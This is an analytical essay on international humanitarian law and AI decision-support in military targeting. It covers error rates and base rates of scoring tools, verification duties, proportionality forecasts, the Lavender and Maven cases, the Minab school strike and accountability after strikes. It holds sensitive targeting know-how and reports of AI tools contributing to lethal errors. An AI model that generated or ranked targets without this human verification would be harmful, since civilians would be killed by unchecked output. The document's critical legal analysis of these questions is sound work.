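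A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Newswav said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". By his account, the two sides disagreed more about whether a supplier may forbid these uses than about the uses themselves.

The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals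 ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The government's worry also applies to the legal reviewer's work, because a supplier who can alter a model can alter its error rates. Her page therefore names a specific version of the model and treats any change to it as a reason to stop using the tool. This protects the unit from careless updates as well as hostile ones.

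Who wins matters little for decision support, though. Summers writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the war with Iran. A bar on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented this, because proposing targets is only decision support. The orchard tool could show an officer 1,000 scores a day and still comply fully with a contract that contained such a bar.

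A contract could go further and limit, for example, the number of nominations per officer. But the supplier seldom knows how many officers are on shift or when the farmers spray, and a customer who dislikes the terms can choose another supplier. Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that a government version of Grok, the chatbot of another competitor, xAI, had contributed to Maven's work in the same war. In that campaign, the system helped send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

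### Whether conditions leave a force too slow

Figures like these also underlie the main objection to conditions, that an opponent who accepts none of them will move faster. The sponsors of the American rules take this objection seriously. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026) opens its case with the pace of Chinese and Russian military AI, then adds that "speed must be matched with care". Small Wars Journal cites a report that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate beyond human scope, and concludes that the safeguards and the speed cannot both be kept.

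Staffing a slower review is more feasible than that suggests. If 5,000 nominations were one day's work, examining them at the slower pace of the orchard trial would take 800 staff-hours, or 100 officers on eight-hour shifts. That is a lot for one headquarters, but the US Army corps that uses Maven now does its targeting with 20 people instead of 2,000, so it could add 100 officers and still keep most of the reduction in staff. Finding enough drones to film 5,000 sites would be harder.

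Software can take over some of the checking. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose attaching legal instruments to AI systems so that software evaluates the relevant rules whenever a system acts. Their proposal is mostly about businesses, but a simple version would suit the orchard tool. The "approve" button could stay locked until the officer has opened a recent video, which would not slow down a careful officer, who would open it anyway. She would still have to judge for herself whether the man in the video is loading pesticide or grenades.

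Annett and Giordano would vary human involvement with the mission. They want mandatory checkpoints and deeper involvement where the risk is high, and would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, where time is short. This works for a missile flying at a ship, but it doesn't settle how much human involvement to require when an attack is both urgent and dangerous to civilians, such as one on a crew about to launch from the yard of a packing shed. Commanders most want to skip the checks in such cases.

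Summers accepts that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, so he argues that they should redesign it and that governments should agree now which judgements to reserve for humans. He also disputes that speed is always an advantage, since even a lawful strike can split a coalition or lose the help of local people who supply intelligence. For example, a farmer whose neighbour died in a mistaken strike is unlikely to report the next launch crew.

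None of this completely removes the harm that the reviewer's conditions can do. They forbid an officer to attack on a score alone, even when a crew is about to launch and no drone or soldier can see the site. Sooner or later a crew will launch its drones because of that rule, and people may die. The law requires only feasible precautions, so another state might allow the attack in such an emergency. This reviewer does not, because the tool is wrong about one site in ten and she cannot know which. Most nominations are not emergencies, however, and a site with no recent launches can usually wait ten minutes for a drone to check it.

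## Using the tool's output in a decision to attack

After a reviewer has approved a tool and set conditions for it, somebody still has to decide whether to attack a particular person at a particular time. Suppose an army is fighting an armed group that buries bombs along the roads around a town. The town has 10,000 adults, and intelligence staff think 100 of them fight for the group. A tool uses phone records to score every adult from 1 to 100. One man scores 94. His phone has been at eleven places where bombs went off, he has spoken to two known fighters, and most of his calls come from numbers that call him only once. The staff open a strike file on him.

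| Step | What the tool supplies | What a person must determine | What the legal adviser should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | His phone number and a score of 94 | Whether the score justifies opening a file | How many people with scores like this turned out to be fighters? |
| Legal status | The label "fighter" | Whether he is a fighting member of the group, a civilian who sometimes takes part, or neither | What has he done, and who saw it? |
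| Verification | A match between his movements and the bomb sites | Whether something innocent explains the match | Which evidence does not come from phone records, and what else could the staff check? |
| Location | An alert when his phone reaches the yard where he sleeps | Whether he is there with it | Has anyone seen him? |
| Civilian harm | "Expected deaths: 0.8" | Who might die or be injured, and what the attack would damage | What does the figure leave out? |
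| Choice of attack | A ranked list of times and weapons | Whether another time, place or weapon would endanger fewer people | Why not wait? |
| Decision | A draft summary of the file | Whether the expected harm is excessive, and whether to go ahead | Could the commander defend the decision without quoting the tool? |

An error at any of these steps can kill a civilian. Renato Wolf therefore argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, from deciding whom to look for to finding him. In one of his examples, staff carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, then order the attack from so high that the pilots hit a similar-looking civilian factory. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for another building. Additional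 Protocol I mainly covers wars between states, but Wolf thinks the duty is probably customary law in conflicts with armed groups too.

The label "fighter" also covers two groups that the law treats differently. On the usual reading, an army may attack a fighting member of an armed group at any time, even when he is asleep, but it may attack a civilian who occasionally helps the group only while he is taking a direct part in the fighting. Both men might call the same people, so phone records can't distinguish them. Wolf finds little sign that armed forces want software to decide which classes of people are lawful targets. People decide that, and the tool then looks for individuals who seem to belong to those classes.

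### What a score of 94 means

The tool has no direct evidence of who belongs to the group, so it relies on what Wolf calls proxy features, which tend to go with membership. A uniform is a proxy feature because it is a very good sign that a soldier belongs to the enemy's forces, but his membership is what makes him a lawful target. Fighters without uniforms show only weaker signs, so the tool combines many of them. According to the magazine +972, the signs that Israel's Lavender system used in Gaza included changing phones often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, though the accuracy of that report is disputed.

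Suppose that in trials the tool flagged 90 per cent of fighters and 2 per cent of everyone else. In this town, it would flag 288 people.

| | Adults in the town | Share flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 2% | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 288 |

Only 90 of the 288, or 31 per cent, are fighters. As with the tool that looked for 20 command posts among 10,000 buildings, a small error rate in a large group produces more wrong names than right ones.

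The result also depends on the staff's guess that the town has 100 fighters. If it has 20, only about 8 per cent of the flagged people are fighters, and if it has 300, the share is 58 per cent. The legal adviser should therefore ask where the guess came from. An officer who believes the town has many fighters will trust the same score more than one who believes it has few, and the tool's output includes neither belief.

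A score of 94 can be read as a 94 per cent chance that the man is a fighter only if somebody has checked that about 94 of every 100 people with that score were fighters. The tool flags everyone above 80, so a man with 94 may well be more likely to be a fighter than the average flagged person, but without such a check nobody knows how much more likely.

Raising the threshold would remove many of the wrong names, but the tool would also miss more fighters. Suppose a stricter setting flags half of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The list would then have about 60 names, 83 per cent of them fighters, but the tool would miss 50 fighters instead of 10, and some of those would go on burying bombs. Wolf treats the choice of threshold as part of the duty to verify, and he expects the commander to weigh the civilians it protects against the fighters it misses. In practice, an engineer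 may have chosen the threshold of 80 because it seemed reasonable.

A quick human check can help but still not be enough. In +972's account, the operator's only check on a Lavender nomination was whether the target was male. If all the fighters in this town are men and half of the wrongly flagged people are women, the same check would remove 99 civilians from the list in a few seconds. It would leave 90 fighters and 99 civilians, so most of the people still on the list would be civilians.

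### Whether a second source adds anything

An allied intelligence agency's own program also flags the man, so the file now lists two sources that agree. But both programs use the same phone records. If the second flags the same 288 people as the first, the share of fighters among those flagged by both is still 31 per cent.

By contrast, informants who know nothing about the phone data can add a lot, even if they are not especially reliable, because their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If they recognise 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of other people, they would name 72 fighters and about 10 others among the 288. Fighters would then make up 88 per cent of the people they name.

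The calculation fails if the two kinds of mistake are connected. An informant may accuse the man only because soldiers have been asking about him. An analyst's report may look like a separate source but rest on the same call records. The adviser has to trace each piece of evidence back to whoever saw, heard or recorded something, and count those origins instead of the documents.

Rechecking the old data can still be useful. Wolf distinguishes this kind of check, where an operator asks whether the nomination looks right, from one that brings in a new fact. He doubts that anyone could retrace the tool's whole calculation in the time military operations usually allow. Without retracing it, an analyst on this file notices that the phone company's records give only the day of each visit, so they can't show whether the man reached the bomb sites before or after the explosions.

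Then she looks up his number and finds it painted on the door of the town's only tow truck. His work would take him to places where bombs had wrecked vehicles, and most people need a tow only once. The two fighters might have had flat batteries.

### How much doubt the law allows

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's manual used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption. Since July 2023, however, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

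The legal scholar Michael Schmitt welcomes the change in a post for *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on the West Point law blog Articles of War, but he rejects the idea that any doubt forbids an attack. He thinks the standard is what a reasonable attacker would do in the circumstances. He also rejects a single percentage of certainty for every case, although armed forces have used phrases that sound like one, such as "reasonable certainty" in Iraq and "near certainty" for American counterterrorism strikes. He would accept more doubt when the target is more valuable and less when a mistake would do more harm.

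An attack on the tow-truck driver based on the score alone would fail this standard. In 2016, Schmitt and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to recognise the presumption of civilian status at least where most of the evidence supports it. More than two-thirds of the people the tool flags are not fighters. A reasonable officer might act on such odds if the target were extremely dangerous and likely to disappear, but the driver has his phone number on his door and would not be hard to find again.

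Schmitt's sliding scale carries a risk when software labels the target. If the tool labelled the driver "chief bomb-maker", his value as a target would rise, and the scale would then permit an attack despite more doubt about him. Yet the label would be based on the same phone records that left the doubt. Schmitt partly guards against this by reducing the target's value for three uncertainties: whether the identification is right, whether the attack will succeed, and whether success will have the desired effect. If those chances were 31, 90 and 50 per cent, the attack would have only a 14 per cent chance of achieving its purpose. He thinks trained officers usually make these reductions by intuition. The adviser should still ask for evidence of the man's rank that is separate from the evidence that he is a fighter.

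Some American lawyers dislike the word "presumption". In a companion post for Articles of War, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts quote the earlier manual's warning that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilians. The group in this town does that. But without the presumption, the 9,900 people who don't fight would suffer for the group's behaviour, even though they have little say in where the fighters live.

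### When a tool is a feasible precaution

After the analyst's discovery, the staff have a suspicion and a good innocent explanation. What they must do next depends on what "feasible" means. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records Algeria's declaration that feasibility depends on the circumstances and on "the information and means available at the time". Wolf explains that the word lets an army consider military burdens, which most rules on attack do not. An army can skip a check on a target if the burden of checking outweighs the benefit to civilians, but it can't deliberately bomb a school on the grounds that sparing it would be a burden.

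That benefit is largest when the tool is often wrong. Wolf compares a system in which 20 of every 100 nominated people are civilians with one in which 1 of every 100 is. Halving the errors would save far more people in the first case, so the law may require a demanding check there but not in the second. In this town, about seven in ten flagged people are civilians, so following the truck with a drone for two nights would be a modest burden.

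The US Department of Defense stressed in 2023 that the law does not prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance". For some targets, that means acting within seconds. The staff have more time with the driver, because he has lived at the same yard for nine years and they can reduce the danger in the meantime by sending patrols along another road.

Software can be one of the available means. Suppose the army has a second program that compares every nominated person with the town's lists of medical staff, firefighters and recovery drivers. It takes a minute to run and would have found the tow truck before the analyst did. An officer who had access to the program, knew it worked and did not use it would struggle to show she had done everything feasible. The treaty doesn't clearly oblige a state to buy such a program, but once staff have it, they probably have to use it.

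The same reasoning can apply to the tool that made the nomination. Wolf regards the choice between working by hand and working with software as a precaution in itself. An army may have to use whichever method mistakes fewer civilians for fighters, even if that is the slower manual one. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must make more of these mistakes.

The claim that such tools protect civilians is a separate matter, which Stewart and Hinds (2023) examined critically for the Red Cross in *Algorithms of war*. States have not settled how the rules apply. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) still listed precautions in attack among the topics for future talks. Until states settle the question, an adviser can compare the army's practice with and without the tool, as in the orchard trial.

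Whether a program counts as a feasible precaution also depends on whether its output is used to support an attack or to question one. A program that warns "this person may be a recovery driver" can be wrong half the time and still be a useful precaution, since staff lose only a few minutes to each false warning. But if a program is wrong half the time about who is a fighter, its output can't justify an attack. This difference follows from the rule on doubt, under which a weak reason may be enough to keep a person off the target list but not to put him on it.

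On the second night, the drone films the driver stopping where no vehicle has broken down. He digs a hole, lowers a canister into it and runs a wire to the ditch. Engineers dig up the canister before dawn and find explosives. His name also appears, next to the word "roads", on a pay list that soldiers captured from the group a month earlier. The tool was right about him, but the staff could not have known that from his score.

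Forces that have classified a man as a target still have to find him. A second tool tracks his phone, but on Fridays his nephew takes out the truck with the phone in it, so an alert from the tracker establishes only where the phone is until a camera shows the man himself. Wolf separates classifying a person as a target from identifying and locating him, because an attack can hit somebody else even when the classification is correct.

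### Two forecasts of 0.8 deaths

The planning software proposes two attacks. One is on the hut in the yard where the driver sleeps, at four in the morning. The other is on the road at midnight, while he is burying a bomb. For each, the screen displays "Expected civilian deaths: 0.8".

| | Hut at four in the morning | Road at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Who may die | The watchman in the next hut | Four cannery workers who share a taxi home |
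| Forecast | 80% chance of one death, otherwise none | 20% chance of four deaths, otherwise none |
| Average | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Likely result of ten such attacks | Eight attacks kill one person each | Two attacks kill four people each |

The harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause under the treaty is not an average over many attacks. The road plan has a one-in-five chance of killing four people, which gives an average of 0.8 deaths, a result no single attack can produce. A commander who approved the plan because she expected less than one death would have overlooked the chance of killing four people. To approve the hut plan, she would have to accept that the watchman would probably die.

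Arithmetic can't settle which of these is worse, and reasonable commanders might disagree. But once the staff know who is in danger, they can look for a safer plan. On the road, the taxi comes round a bend eleven seconds before it would reach the truck, while the missile takes thirty seconds to arrive, so nobody could divert it in time. At the hut, the watchman goes home at six and the driver sleeps until seven, so an attack there at half past six looks much safer than either of the plans on the screen. Precautions come before the weighing of harm against advantage because commanders don't need to ask whether the watchman's death would be excessive if waiting two and a half hours would keep him alive.

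Even the full forecast counts only deaths in the attack itself, not injuries such as the loss of a leg. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) stresses that commanders also have to anticipate indirect and cumulative harm to civilian infrastructure. The yard has a workshop that keeps the town's two water tankers running. If the bomb destroyed it, people might fall ill from dirty water weeks later, and the 0.8 figure would not include them.

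### Whether numbers displace judgement

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations". She sees them as the latest stage in a longer habit of turning legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models. Her main example is the American "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher-level approval. People can anchor on such a figure, adjusting their judgement around it instead of starting from the facts. They then give less attention to matters that have no number, such as the water tankers. Dorsey worries that the speed and scale of AI will make this worse.

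Dorsey cites another international lawyer, Taylor Woodcock, who objects most strongly to software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. Such software compares the case with patterns in past data, while the law requires a judgement about this attack in its own circumstances. It also has no common unit for weighing a watchman's life against a safer road, and choosing one would mean putting a value on his life. Woodcock is less opposed to tools that only supply information, but thinks they too can steer the commander's reasoning by what they select. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* applies a related argument to distinction and precautions, and holds that AI is making the law of targeting as a whole more mechanical.

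One reply is that commanders have long used figures. Somebody has to estimate the expected harm, and "a few civilians" is just a vaguer estimate. American staffs were using software to estimate civilian harm well before the current generation of AI. The cut-off value determined only who had to approve the attack, not whether it was lawful. Staff can also compare a number with what happened and correct their method, which they can't do with "light casualties". Dorsey herself accepts that these tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

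This reply is convincing for forecasts of harm. A commander who refused to look at a forecast would be no more humane, and would know less about the people near the target. But it does not justify software that labels an attack "proportionate", because a better casualty estimate does not answer Woodcock's objection.

Dorsey's concern about thresholds is also justified here. If the army's rules sent an attack to a general only when the expected deaths reached one, a major could approve either plan, because each has 0.8 expected deaths. The general would not hear about the one-in-five chance of killing four cannery workers. But the problem arises because the rule relies on an average, and part of the remedy is to provide more numbers. The screen should show the chance of each outcome and who the people at risk are, and the rule should take the worst plausible outcome into account.

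Anchoring is harder to prevent, because people can't simply disregard a figure they have seen. One simple measure is for the commander to write down who she thinks is near the target before the software displays its estimate. If she writes "the watchman, perhaps a customer" and the software then displays 0.8, she can ask whether the estimate left out the customer. She might never have thought of him if she had seen the 0.8 first.

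### What to write in the file

"Score 94, expected deaths 0.8, approved" would fit hundreds of other files equally well, so it reveals nothing about why the commander chose this attack. A reasoned entry contains facts that belong to one case, and it explains how they led to the decision. On Tuesday, after the analyst found the tow truck, the commander might have written:

> **More information is needed.** His calls and movements fit a bomb-layer, but he drives a tow truck, and they fit that job too. We do not know whether he reached the bomb sites before or after the explosions. The allied program uses the same records, so I give it no extra weight. Follow the truck by drone for two nights. If it stops where no vehicle has broken down, bring the file back. Otherwise, close it.

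This identifies the doubt, the check that could resolve it and the result that would change her mind. A request for "more intelligence" would specify none of these, and the staff might return with results from a third program that used the same phone records.

The tool has also flagged the nephew, with a score of 83, because his own phone travels in the truck on Fridays. His file ends differently:

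> **The nomination is rejected.** The drone followed him all Friday. He towed three cars and buried nothing. His name is not on the pay list, and being related to a fighter does not make him one. Our only evidence against him is the phone records, which his job explains. Treat him as a civilian. Tell the technician that the tool confuses recovery drivers with bomb-layers, and do not nominate him again without new evidence from another source.

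The commander explains why the evidence against the nephew is too weak and makes sure that he can't be put back on the list next week because of the same records. She hasn't proved that he is innocent, and doesn't have to. The technician also learns of an error that may affect other names on the list.

By Friday evening she can decide about the uncle:

> **I approve the attack for Saturday at 06:30, at the hut.** The target is a fighting member of the group. The drone filmed him burying a bomb on Wednesday, engineers dug it up, and the captured pay list names him. None of this comes from phone records. I rejected the road plan because we could not divert the missile if the taxi came. I rejected 04:00 because the watchman would probably die. At 06:30 I expect no civilian deaths, though somebody could arrive early. The smallest missile should leave the workshop standing. Stopping him will make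 the road safer for our patrols within days. I do not consider the remaining risk excessive. Cancel if the watchman has not left, if anyone else is in the yard, or if the camera has not shown the target himself.

One merit of this entry is that the adviser can disagree with it. He might doubt that the group will take more than a day to replace the driver, or ask how anyone knows what the missile would do to the workshop. The entry includes neither the score nor the 0.8, because by then the commander had better reasons. The conditions at the end matter as much as the approval, since the person watching the screen on Saturday may be a lieutenant who has never read the file.

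At 06:04 the watchman leaves. At 06:20 the driver opens his door, then goes back inside. At 06:27 a man nobody recognises walks into the yard carrying two glasses of tea. The planning software still forecasts no civilian deaths at that hour. The lieutenant cancels the attack and notes in the file that an unknown man, possibly a visitor, is in the yard, that the target is still in the hut, and that they should try again tomorrow.

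## Establishing afterwards who decided what

The lieutenant who cancelled the attack on the tow-truck driver wrote down why, so a later reader can follow the decision. Approvals are harder to reconstruct. A signature shows that somebody approved an attack, but an officer who studied the target for an hour and one who pressed a button by reflex sign the same form. If the attack kills the wrong people, an investigator has to find out what the officer checked before signing. In September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

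### Telling judgement from approval

Suppose an AI tool identifies a building as a drone workshop and nominates it as a target. A captain approves the strike, but the building is a veterinary clinic, and the missile kills the vet and a girl. The captain tells the investigator that she weighed everything and made up her own mind. She may well believe this even if it isn't true, so the investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on her memory.

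| Question | Where to look | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What did the screen show her? | A saved copy of the screen and the software version | A screen rebuilt later may include facts that arrived after the strike |
| How long did she look? | Times at which she opened and closed the file | Colleagues may already have spent days on the target, or the file may have stayed open over lunch |
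| What else did she consult? | Video she played, calls she made, questions she sent to analysts | Several reports may repeat one source |
| What reasons did she record? | Her entry and the time she wrote it | A language model may have drafted it, or she may have written it after hearing about the girl |
| How often did she reject the tool's output? | Her decisions over several months | A low figure is harmless if the tool is seldom wrong |
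| Could she have refused? | What happened to earlier refusals and to the people who made them | The written procedure may allow refusals that nobody dares to make |

An investigator can learn little from the rejection rate without knowing how often the tool is wrong about similar targets. If it is wrong 10 times in 100 and the captain refused 3 of the last 100 nominations she reviewed, then she approved about 7 wrong ones even if all her refusals were correct. If it is wrong only 2 times in 100, 3 refusals are no cause for concern.

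Investigators need to compare the recorded reasons across files. If the phrase "activity consistent with drone assembly" appears in 340 of them, the captain probably didn't think of it herself. A remark about the blue van in the yard is better evidence of her own judgement, because she could have made it only after watching the video.

To establish whether an officer could refuse a target, the investigator should trace what followed some real refusals. If the last officer to refuse six targets in a week had been reassigned to the motor pool by the end of the month, her successor will have noticed and may have felt less free to refuse.

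The investigator can also give the captain's file to twenty other officers, showing the label "drone workshop" to only half of them. If most of those without the label spot the animal cages behind the building, and hardly anyone with the label does, the label would have misled most officers in her position. If nearly everyone spots the cages either way, the lapse looks more like her own. The officers aren't told what happened, because the law judges an attacker on the information reasonably available at the time, and the cages look obvious to anyone who already knows the building was a clinic.

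### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy?

The best-known allegations that people merely approved a machine's targets concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. Most come from +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, whose April 2024 investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described three systems: the Gospel, which nominates buildings as targets; Lavender, which rates how likely people are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad; and Where's Daddy?, which alerts staff when a man marked as a target enters his family home.

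According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior one. The former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said the Gospel produced 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

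One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour shifts. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Its orders require analysts to examine each target independently. It says it uses its AI systems at the start of the targeting process, with further checks afterwards, including by legal advisers, and it denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

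| Question | The officers' account | The military's account | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people see? | The machine's choice, with no duty to study the raw intelligence | Information from several sources | The screen and the files |
| How long did they look? | About 20 seconds | An independent examination, with no time given | The logs, and any work by others beforehand |
| How often did they refuse? | No figure | No figure | Everything |
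| Could they refuse? | Superiors pressed them for more targets | Several stages at which staff can drop a target | What happened to people who refused |

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A database can also rank people, and officers can ignore an order that requires an independent examination. The dispute is mostly about whether the 20 seconds were the whole human examination or only its last step. If they were the whole examination, the approvals did not meet the duty to verify. If an analyst had already spent a day on the same man, the figure is much less damaging. The officers are good witnesses to how long they took, but they may not know what colleagues did earlier or what other units did later in the war.

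Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people without privileged access struggle to identify a tool's exact role in a particular attack, or even what technology it uses. Human Rights Watch studied four Israeli digital tools used in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding supports the concern about errors, but it doesn't establish how any particular family came to be killed.

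Where's Daddy? needs a different test because it locates people the army has already classified as targets. The officers described strikes that came hours after an alert, without a new check that the man was still at home. An investigator would compare the times of the alert, the last sighting and the impact.

### What Maven did in the war with Iran

American officials have been more open about their use of AI in the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described the Maven Smart System at a conference held by its maker, Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven merged radar signals, images and intercepted communications into a single picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated plans of attack, including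 munitions.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Armed forces prepare for the first day of a war long in advance, so staff had probably studied many of these sites for years, and the number doesn't prove that nobody examined them. But any fresh check had to cover a great many places at once.

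According to TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*, members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether people reviewed the AI's output, at what point they did so, and whether a person had verified one target, a primary school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the strike on the school because an investigation was under way.

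### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and there is still no final count.

The evidence that the United States struck the school is strong. American military investigators reached that conclusion provisionally in March. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The mission found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The White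 House and the State Department rejected the findings.

Accounts differ on why the building was a target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the US had classified it as a naval facility and that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. The strike's planners never saw the analyst's note because their computer systems did not exchange information. But Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the UN mission found the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there.

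These accounts point to different failures. An old label can sit unnoticed in a database for years, while a report about a commander would have drawn somebody's attention to this particular building. Both accounts may be true, since a false report about a commander looks more credible if the database still lists the building as a naval facility.

Reports about AI's part in the strike have also shifted. In March Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the early speculation about AI wrong. In October Bloomberg published a fuller account from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises. By this account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the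 first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the attack. Retired General David Petraeus gave his opinion, rather than a finding, that a person made the final call.

People could have made the original mistake and Maven could still have carried it onto the target list. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues similarly that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. Even so, a recommendation by Maven wouldn't prove that Maven caused the strike. If the building was already in a war plan from before Maven, planners might have attacked it anyway. If it had sat unnoticed among thousands of old entries until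 Maven ranked it highly, the ranking mattered a great deal. Or Maven may have contributed only by producing so many other targets that nobody had time to check this one. Nothing published so far establishes which of these happened.

The legal failure is easier to identify. The UN mission blamed the US for not updating its intelligence and not confirming that the building was still a military objective. It called this "beyond mere negligence" and found that the US had acted recklessly (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). Staff who had to check a thousand sites in a morning would have had very little time, but the school's location was fixed and the US chose the day the war began. As Human Rights Watch argues, an attacker can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions.

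Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* considers choices made before the strike was approved. It describes targeting platforms that let planners choose their data and that can flag old entries. It argues that if staff entered outdated data, the failure to configure the platform properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. This argument depends on unconfirmed facts and may not fit the reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If the warnings appeared, that part of the platform worked, and investigators would need to establish who dismissed them.

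The Pentagon's investigation could answer much of this. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. EconoTimes reported on 23 October that the findings were still unpublished, and officials reportedly planned to withhold them until after the November elections.

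### How blame settles on the nearest person

If investigators find that an officer approved the school as a target and look no further, that officer may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued in 2019 that a person with little control over events in a complex automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the system and those who built it.

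The collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* in 2017 partly fits this idea. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. When the crew used their touch screens to move the speed control to the second station, they unknowingly moved the steering too. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The crew then tried to slow the ship, but the screen controlled its two propeller shafts separately, and they slowed only one. That helped swing the ship into the path of a tanker, which hit it about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

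The Navy prosecuted the captain and the chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system, and both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. But the National Transportation Safety Board named the Navy's poor oversight as the main cause, because it had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The Board listed the backup steering mode as a contributing cause. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers, which suggests that the crew were not the only ones at fault.

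The captain was partly a crumple zone, but the design's contribution to the mistake didn't excuse everyone who made it. He had taken the ship into one of the world's busiest straits without putting his most experienced people at the controls. The Navy also removed several admirals after a series of accidents that year.

The captain who approved the strike on the clinic is in a similar position. Her signature makes her the easiest person to find, while the engineer who left the yard out of the picture may have moved to another company. If nine in ten officers make the same mistake in the replay, punishing her won't prevent others from making it. But if she dismissed a warning that the picture was four years old, that alone is enough to explain why she is to blame.

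### Where responsibility can fall

| Who | What they may have to answer for | What an investigator would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | Breaches of the law by its armed forces, for which it owes reparation | That its forces carried out the attack and broke a rule, even if nobody can name the individual at fault |
| **Commanders** | Ordering an unlawful attack, or failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | What they knew or should have known, and what they could have done |
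| **Operators and analysts** | Passing on a target they had not verified, or hiding doubts about it | What they saw, and whether checking was their job |
| **Reviewers** | Approving a tool despite known failures, or leaving out an obvious condition | What the tests had revealed before the approval |
| **Developers** | Defects they concealed or carelessly caused | What they knew, what they told the customer, and who set the specifications |

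Several people can be responsible for the same strike, and one person's fault doesn't cancel another's. Even if the reviewer of the clinic tool knew that the tool misidentified cages as drone racks and told nobody, the captain still had to look at the building.

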